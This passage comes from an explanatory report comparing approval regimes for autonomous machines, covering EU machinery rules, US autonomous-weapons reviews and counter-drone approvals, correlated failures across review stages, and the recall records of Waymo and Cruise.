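The EU's AI Act also affects some machines. It treats an AI safety component as "high-risk" if the product needs outside assessment under certain other EU laws, which originally included the Machinery Regulation. The duties for such products were due to apply from 2 August 2027 under the act as adopted in 2024, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. Their deal would also take machinery largely out of the act's direct scope and let the European Commission add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation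 instead. Robot makers therefore have to prepare for the Machinery Regulation first.

Humanoids pose a further problem because the usual safety standards assume a machine is safe once its power is off, which isn't true of a robot that has to balance. ISO's robotics committee is writing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels, and expects to publish it in 2028. The standard could settle, for example, what a humanoid should do when someone presses its emergency stop while it is carrying a load on a slope.

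European manufacturers can't wait for it, because the Machinery Regulation applies a year or more earlier. When a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, the manufacturer has to justify its own solution, such as having the G1 stop by standing still and keeping its balance. An assessor must then decide, without an agreed test, whether standing still is safe enough.

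In early 2026, a technical committee under China's industry ministry released an overall plan for such standards, covering humanoid robots and *embodied intelligence*, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. It lists the standards China has or intends to write and shows how they fit together. Its six parts cover common foundations, computing and learned models, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. The plan doesn't create a committee that approves releases, and a standard listed in it becomes a condition of sale only if the government makes that standard mandatory or another law refers to it. The plan could still save a lot of duplicated work, since a manufacturer that buys hands from one company and a control model from another needs the two to meet compatible requirements.

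### Two senior reviews for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense has a stricter procedure for some weapons. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can still watch and stop it.

Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. A working group supports the officials, with representatives from offices including legal counsel, testing,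 AI and military planning. All its members must be government employees or serving military personnel, so a contractor's engineers can't sit on it.

At the first review, the officials must confirm that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, limits attacks to the time and area the commander intends, and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. The developers also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, the officials must confirm that tests covered realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to fool the weapon, and that the final legal review is complete. Developers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unexpected behaviour, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, its data or the way people use it.

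The first review is required before formal development, but engineers may have been working on the technology for years by then. Formal development begins at a set point in the procurement process for major programmes and after a preliminary design review for others. The directive's definition of fielding also excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so a service can try out a prototype before either senior review, although ordinary test and safety rules still apply.

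Some weapons don't need the senior reviews at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or mass attacks, if they target equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against equipment
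- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers.

These exemptions depend on the intended use as well as the technology. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision would be exempt, but the same gun would need both reviews if the navy meant it to select people as targets. The directive doesn't cover unarmed machines, so these three officials would not review the software of a driverless army lorry, even though the lorry could run over and kill a soldier.

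A modified weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. This is broader than the EU's definition of a substantial modification, because a new algorithm or environment can require new reviews even if nobody adds a protective device. The directive gives no measure of how large the difference must be. The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review when the service developing it asks, so the service makes the first judgement about its own weapon, much as Boeing did about which changes to the 737 MAX were significant.

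### The waiver, and what is known about the reviews

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The deputy secretary can waive only the senior approval and the conditions attached to it. The separate requirements for testing and a legal review still apply.

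Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. Congress has since passed a law for the 2026 financial year that requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The committees can question the department and put pressure on it, but they hear about the waiver after it has been issued, and notification doesn't give them a veto.

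The public knows very little about how the reviews work in practice. In 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or the department had granted waivers. In 2023, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular system.

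The department must now report to Congress every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). But senior officials still haven't publicly confirmed whether the US is developing such weapons, so people outside the government can't tell whether the officials have rejected any weapon, attached conditions to one or sent one back for more tests.

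KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. The office that helps teach staff about those guidelines was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three of those posts by February.

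Senior officials are supposed to verify before fielding that a monitoring system is in place, so it is worrying that almost a third of the project officials surveyed couldn't say whether there would be one. However, the survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and it wasn't limited to weapons that need senior review. The guidelines were also never binding.

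### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is meant to speed up the military's use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for rigorous testing and for AI systems that people can monitor and correct. Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, say the order places accountability within the military chain of command instead of with external regulators.

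The order would change who controls updates by barring companies from disabling an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or from making material changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. For a fleet of military robots, this is a useful safeguard against unreviewed updates from the supplier. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault could not stop the robots on its own, so the military would need people who could order a halt at any hour.

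The June order also followed a dispute about whether a supplier can refuse a use. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. The order tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year.

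A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a hurried revision that weakened the safeguards could lead to weapons killing American troops, allied forces or civilians. He wrote that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces, and that an enemy who understood this could trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. He asked how the department would prevent this, whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the group developing these weapons had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

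The point about deliberate trickery is the strongest, because the usual reasoning about rare faults fails when an enemy can cause them on purpose. A weapon might mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one only in an unusual combination of light and markings. That combination might occur by chance once in 100,000 encounters, but an enemy who discovers it can create it every day, against every weapon that runs the same software. Random testing gives little protection against this, so the review needs people who actively try to fool the weapon.

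There is still a reasonable case for revising the directive. It requires "rigorous" tests of AI but doesn't set out how to do them, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes the lack of specific testing protocols for the technology. The June order separately called for standard test methods within 120 days. Adding those methods to the directive could make the reviews better as well as faster, while widening the exemptions would only make them faster.

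By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there were no public reports of a revised directive, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force. The department must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but it doesn't have to publish the explanation.

### Counting delay as a risk

After a series of unauthorised drone flights over military bases, Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September changing how the Pentagon approves defences against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Officials who handle requests for counter-drone equipment must now treat delay as an operational risk. The memo also calls for a single process that would authorise tested systems to operate within days or weeks instead of months.

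ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out the main rules. If another part of the government has already approved or tested a system, officials must use that work to speed up their own decision. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, they must issue an interim, conditional or time-limited approval while the remaining paperwork continues. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force on drones. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need.

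Many of these weapons would be exempt from the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 anyway, because they are supervised by an operator and defend bases against equipment. The memo therefore matters most for the ordinary safety and legal reviews, which are often the only ones they get.

The basic argument is sound, since a base without a working defence is also at risk, but whether a delay is justified depends on the size of that risk. Suppose a base expects one harmful drone attack in five years, and a new system would stop half of such attacks. A two-month delay then allows an average of about 0.017 attacks that the system would have stopped. If two more months of testing have a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise injure one person, they prevent an average of 0.05 injuries. The delay is worthwhile unless an attack injures more than three people on average. If the base expects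 an attack every month, the same delay allows an average of one such attack, and the commander should probably use the system straight away and continue testing.

Reusing an earlier approval saves time and loses little if the earlier evidence still applies. For weapons safety, the memo allows services to skip a repeat review only if the system, configuration and use are the same and no material change has created a new risk (*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer). That condition would have excluded Ariane 5, which flew old software on a new path. Reviewers should count the surroundings as part of the use, because a jammer that is harmless at a desert base might interfere with aircraft or ambulance radios near a city, even when used against the same drones.

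Interim approvals resemble the limits that Waymo's board attaches to a release, and can be a good way to collect evidence while a fleet is small. They are safer if they expire automatically, because a temporary approval can easily become permanent if an official has to act to end it and must explain any refusal to a higher office.

The memo's biggest weakness is the pressure it puts on reviewers to approve. An official who refuses approval has to sign an explanation and send it to more senior officials, but the rules described in these accounts don't require this of officials who approve. By Koopman's definition, this makes reviewers less independent, because one verdict brings them more trouble than the other. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected memo of 5 November has officials record delays and denials as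 a "risk of inaction". The department could remove much of this bias by also requiring a signed reason for each approval, with a record of the risk of acting.

The corrected version also dropped a line about coordinating a fielding review with a particular deputy general counsel. The Pentagon didn't immediately explain the change, which may be only administrative, since the corrected version also sent completed legal reviews through a different adviser. The department stressed in its announcement that the memo doesn't authorise anyone to compromise the safety of the public or service members.

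### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

The best-known civilian argument for early release comes from RAND. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared the effects of letting driverless cars go on sale in the US once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They modelled road deaths in hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved.

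Over the long term, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in every future considered, often over half a million more. Over the shorter term, it saved more in nearly all of them. This is because the policy prevents deaths that would have occurred while the country waited, and because developers may improve the cars sooner by learning from their use.

To illustrate the first effect, suppose driverless cars could replace 100 billion miles of human driving a year, about 3% of the US total. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause 1,090 deaths a year over that distance. Cars that were 10% safer would save 109 lives a year, so waiting ten years for a better car would result in 1,090 more deaths, even if the early cars never improved. A regulator who refuses a release is responsible for those deaths too, although nobody can identify the people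 who would have survived.

The most serious reply is that it is hard to tell when a car is 10% safer. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 10% lower death rate with 95% confidence, the cars would need to drive about 55 billion miles. The full deployment in the example would take more than six months to drive that far, and a cautious release at 1% of its size would take 55 years. If the cars were instead 10% more dangerous, the full deployment would kill an extra 109 people a year. The policy therefore requires knowledge that a regulator can mostly get only by allowing the cars on the road.

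Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so counting them would give an answer sooner. The same calculation for injuries requires about 770 million miles, which a large commercial fleet could drive. Regulators would then have to assume that a car that injures fewer people also kills fewer. That assumption is plausible, but it could be wrong if the software avoided many minor crashes and occasionally caused a deadly one at high speed.

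Another reply is that early release may not speed up progress as much as is assumed in the model. Developers can learn a lot from a few hundred cars, especially early on, when faults are frequent. The thousandth car in the same city adds as much risk as the tenth but less new information. Limited release therefore sacrifices fewer of the benefits than one would expect from comparing only a full release with a ban.

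A bad release can also delay the whole industry. After Baidu's taxis stopped in Wuhan, the authorities paused new permits for its competitors as well. If a serious accident leads to a long ban, releasing cars early could lead to more deaths than waiting. This risk is hard to estimate, and regulators who fear public anger could use it to justify almost any delay.

A car could also be 10% safer overall than a human driver and still hit more pedestrians, so regulators would need separate results for each group of road users.

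These replies weaken the case for releasing cars widely at 10%, but they don't justify waiting for 90%. Kalra and Groves are right that perfection is the wrong standard. A sensible regulator would allow a limited release once there was good evidence that the cars were at least as safe as the drivers they replaced, then expand it as the evidence improved. A new release for the warehouse robots saves lives only if the old software or the forklifts it replaces are more dangerous, and a company that only wants to move pallets faster can't claim that waiting causes deaths.

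### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who tests | Who reviews | Who can refuse | After release | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation, driverless vehicles | Manufacturer | National approval authority | The authority | Monitoring and reporting | Provisional approval for new technology |
| US federal rules, vehicles | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Nobody before sale | Investigations and recalls | Exemptions from standards for up to 2,500 vehicles a year |
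| California, driverless taxis | Company | Motor-vehicle department and utilities commission | Either agency | Reports, restrictions and suspensions | Testing permits allow limited use first |
| EU, most machinery (from January 2027) | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Nobody outside before sale | Inspections and removal from the market | None needed for outside approval |
| EU, self-evolving safety components (from January 2027) | Manufacturer and notified body | Notified body | Notified body | Software records, inspections and removal from the market | Early sale in a declared EU emergency |
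| China, humanoid standards system | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Nobody under the system itself | Depends on the standard | None needed |
| US autonomous weapons | Military services and their contractors | Three senior officials, twice | The same officials | Monitoring, and new tests after changes | Four exempt groups, and a waiver for urgent need |
| US counter-drone equipment | Military services and other agencies | Safety, legal and technical officials | The same officials, with a signed reason | New safety review if a material change adds risk | Interim approvals and reuse of earlier ones |

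## How much assurance do the stages give together?

Three checks in a row sound much safer than one. Suppose testing, committee review and limited release each miss 10% of the dangerous faults that reach them. If the misses are independent, the share of faults that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000.

Now suppose instead that 5% of dangerous faults are invisible to every stage, and that each stage misses 5% of the rest. If nobody at the company has thought of workers who climb through a gap in the racks, for example, no stage will look for them, and the monitoring won't count near misses with them. A stage that checked all the faults would miss almost the same share as before:

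0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975.

But the share that gets past all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%, which is 50 times as many. For 1,000 dangerous faults, the two cases look like this:

| | Independent misses | 5% of faults invisible to every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found by testing | 900 | 903 |
| Found by the committee | 90 | 45 |
| Found in limited release | 9 | 2 |
| Never found | 1 | 50 |

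The company knows only about the faults it finds, so it can't know the figures in the last row. Its results look better in the second case because the number of new faults falls faster from stage to stage. A manager who saw that only two faults were found during limited release could easily conclude that the software was almost clean. Planting known faults to test the reviewers wouldn't correct this impression, because engineers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

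Improving the existing stages hardly helps either. Even if each stage missed only 1% of the visible faults, 5% of all faults would still get through, because they are invisible to all the existing stages. A fourth check that found half of these invisible faults would help more, because the share getting through would fall to 2.5%.

The 5% is only an illustration. Even if only 1% of faults were invisible to every stage, more than ten times as many faults would get through as if the stages were independent.

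### Why separate efforts fail together

Software engineers encountered this problem with *N-version programming*, in which separately written programs vote. Duplicate hardware had made machines more reliable because parts often wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that the same does not immediately follow for software, where failures come from design mistakes.

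Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained the difficulty mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. If two teams work entirely separately, the chance that both versions fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

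(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, so versions tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate.

For example, suppose a version fails on 1% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two versions fail together on 0.01% of them. Now suppose instead that half of all versions fail on each of the hardest 2% of inputs, and no version fails on the rest. The average is still 1%, but two versions fail together on 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5% of inputs, again 50 times as many. The approval-chain calculation has the same form, with faults in place of inputs and missed faults in place of failures.

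Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) to teams that use different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for another. If θ_A and θ_B describe the difficulty for the two methods, the chance of a joint failure is

(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance can be negative, so two checks can do better than independence predicts. Suppose half of the warehouse robot's faults are timing errors and half are hazards the engineers overlooked. Bench tests miss 2% of the timing errors and 18% of the overlooked hazards, while an outside reviewer misses 18% of the timing errors and 2% of the overlooked hazards. Each misses 10% of faults overall, but together they miss 0.36%, compared with 1% under independence. If the reviewer had the same weaknesses as the bench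 tests, the two checks would together miss 1.64%.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They asked 27 students at two US universities to write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million more and checked the results against another program that had already been through several million tests.

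The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together in about 126 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, ten times as many, and in two of those eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed in 323 tests, and one program from the University of California, Irvine, failed in all of the same tests. If those two programs had failed independently, less than one shared failure would be expected.

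About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but not at the computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Even the most experienced programmer of real-time systems made several mistakes that others had made.

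Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this application. Most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year, and the longest program had only about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment can't give a general figure for how often programs fail together, but it does show that working separately is not enough to justify multiplying the failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

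The question is practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, language models have made extra versions of a program cheap. But a company that gets all its versions from the same model has even less reason to assume that the versions will contain different mistakes.

### From programmers to testers and reviewers

An approval chain is more forgiving than a set of program versions that vote, because one tester or reviewer who notices a dangerous fault can be enough to stop the release, if that person has the power to do so. With three program versions, two that make the same mistake can outvote the correct one.

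In another way, the chain is worse than Knight and Leveson's experiment, because they kept their programmers apart, while an approval committee normally works from documents that the developers wrote. If the hazard list omits people who crouch, the committee will see results for every hazard on the list but none for crouching people. Some government reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX worked from a description of a weaker system than the one Boeing had built. Adding more reviewers with the same description would not have corrected the error.

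The stages also involve different kinds of work, the situation Littlewood and Miller analysed. Driving a robot can reveal a slow computer that the safety case doesn't mention, and reading the safety case can reveal an omitted hazard that would take years to appear on one robot. There is good reason to expect the failures of these activities to overlap less than those of 27 attempts at the same program. But neither an organisation chart nor the experiment shows how large the overlap is.

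The warehouse company can make the stages more different by giving the people at each stage different information. Before reading the developers' hazard list, committee members could spend a morning watching people work and write their own list. An outside tester could receive the robot and a description of its job, but not the developers' test plan. The committee could also choose some recordings from the raw test data, since a summary includes only what its writer thought important.

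During limited release, the company should collect reports that don't depend on the robot's own sensors. A robot that fails to detect a person may also fail to record a near miss with that person. Ceiling cameras or a report form for workers could record incidents missing from the robot's log. These checks are worth adding if they find different faults from the existing checks, even if they are no better overall.

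### Waymo's crash record

Waymo provides the best available test of an approval chain in service, because its cars have driven many miles without human drivers and it publishes its crash data. Favarò and colleagues say that results after deployment should eventually confirm the predictions made at approval for a specific operating domain, and Waymo says that its results do.

Outsiders can't check that claim, because Waymo doesn't publish the predictions. They can use the public data only to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. If Waymo had predicted a 90% reduction in a certain kind of crash and achieved 70%, its cars would still be safer than human drivers, but its approval process would have been too optimistic.

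By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its results were:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
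| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require, and the human figures come from police records and estimates of local traffic. Waymo counts all crashes, whoever caused them. It gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most, because a dense city centre has more crashes per mile than a suburb. Peer-reviewed papers describe the method, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

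The differences are too large to be chance. Waymo had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With so few Waymo crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

One of the larger adjustments is for human drivers' crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human benchmark accordingly. It acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit every city, since reporting rates may differ. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, but the estimated number prevented would fall from 841 to about 510.

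Waymo's percentage reduction in injury crashes in each city depends heavily on the human crash rate used as the benchmark. Waymo's own rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, and this difference accounts for most of the gap between the 90% reduction in San Francisco and the 65% reduction in Los Angeles.

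There are more basic limits to the comparison:

- The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo's cars may have a smaller advantage over a sober professional, but there are no public data good enough to compare them with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.
- The benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.
- None of the cities gets much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.
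- The benchmark excludes freeways, so it can't show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers there.

The distance is also very close to the 275 million miles that RAND calculated for demonstrating a human-level death rate, but it does not demonstrate one. RAND's figure applied to driving without any deaths, and Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries together. The miles also come from many software versions.

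The number of crashes can rise even as the cars get safer. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The rate matters more to a passenger choosing a ride, but a city deciding how many cars to allow also has to consider the total.

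### Faults that came through anyway

Waymo's recalls are a better guide to what its approval process misses. One recall concerns school buses, which drivers in the US generally must not pass while children are getting on or off. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software classified some cars that were stopping for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its stop arm was still out.

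According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company installed the software widely in mid-September, nearly four weeks after its release date, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Testing, approval and the early weeks of release had all failed to expose the fault. The danger came from the new prediction method's effect on an older feature, which is the kind of connection that change-impact analysis should find. The new method was probably not dangerous by itself.

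Waymo's monitoring detected the first incident. In October, its engineers traced the cause while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then, eight weeks had passed since the first incident and the fault had led to 12 traffic citations. There were no collisions. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 cars.

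On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix was adequate, because most of the reported incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished installing it. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools had documented six. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

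These counts show that the fix didn't solve the whole problem, but not that it was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and NHTSA's inquiry, so more incidents could have occurred after the fix even if the rate per school day fell.

At least one later incident involved a different failure. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five other vehicles also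 passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

Remote human help was supposed to make the car safer when the software was unsure, but in this case the car would have done better to wait. A committee that approves a robot with remote assistance should therefore ask how often the assistants are wrong and whether the robot can reject an answer that contradicts its sensor data.

In the same month, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). An investigation does not mean the software was at fault.

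Freeway construction zones have been harder for Waymo. The dates below come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and, for the later recall, from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it detected and responded to closures |
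| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes | Waymo added restrictions on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Waymo tightened the restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

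On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective work after May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in other states and, on 19 November, filed a recall covering 4,488 cars while it was still working on the remedy.

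None of the 11 incidents in October and November caused a collision or injury, so they would not have worsened the crash rates in Waymo's data. But workers on foot in a closed lane don't expect a car to arrive at speed, and the department didn't have to wait for a death before acting. The ban applies to freeways, which Waymo's human benchmark leaves out, so Waymo can have both an excellent record on city streets and a serious problem on freeways.

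Something similar happened with flooded roads. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down instead of stopping. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In May, it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets.

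A second recall on 19 November involved a car that stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car, which drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. The crash happened in May, and Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted the June recall as Waymo's sixth, so there had been at least eight by late November.

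The repeated incidents suggest a weakness in how companies approve fixes. Engineers diagnose a fault, write a fix based on the diagnosis and test it on the incidents they know about. If the diagnosis is too narrow, the fix and the tests will be too. Waymo's filings don't establish that this happened, but the dates are consistent with it. A release board could reduce this risk by asking someone who hasn't seen the diagnosis to design some of the tests.

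Several recalls don't by themselves mean Waymo is careless. It can update every car it owns within weeks, and each of these faults became public because the company or an authority was looking for it. A company with poor monitoring might have fewer recalls and more undiscovered faults. How often a problem returned after a fix is more worrying than the number of recalls.

### Permits and missing information at Cruise

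Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, also had official permission for its driverless taxis. California's motor-vehicle department gave it a deployment permit in September 2021, and in June 2022 the utilities commission let it charge for rides, at first only at night in part of San Francisco. On 10 August 2023, the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo run paid services throughout the city at all hours, despite the fire department's objections.

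The crash that Koopman and Widen describe happened less than eight weeks later, on 2 October. A Cruise car hit a pedestrian and stopped. Its software wrongly treated the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met the motor-vehicle department the next day. The department later said that Cruise had shown it video of the crash only up to the first stop, and that another government agency had told it about the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had meant to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had caused problems and nobody had explained the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA.

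On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. In 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its crash reports and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

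Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By September 2023, its cars had driven about five million miles without a human driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5% and 39%. More driving of the same kind was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault in time.

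Two state agencies had approved the service, but they had no independent view of how the software behaved after a collision and depended on what Cruise certified and chose to report. This shared blind spot is especially serious because a company that withholds a fact can hide it from every outside reviewer at once. The sanctions concerned trust in the company's reports as well as the crash, since a regulator that can't trust those reports loses most of its evidence about the company's other cars.

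### Robots that work off the road

Researchers can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because they know how many crashes the cars have had, how far they have driven and how often people crash on similar streets. A comparable record for warehouse robots would need the number of injuries, the hours the robots worked near people and the injury rate for the forklifts or workers they replaced.

Accident reports give the number of injuries, but not the number of robots in use or how much they work near people. US employers must report work-related deaths, amputations and hospital admissions, so accidents like the pallet injury of 2019 can become public. But ten such injuries in a year would be a far lower rate for Amazon's million robots than for a fleet of 5,000. Robots in closed areas should also count for less than robots in aisles full of people, because they have far fewer chances to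 hurt anyone.

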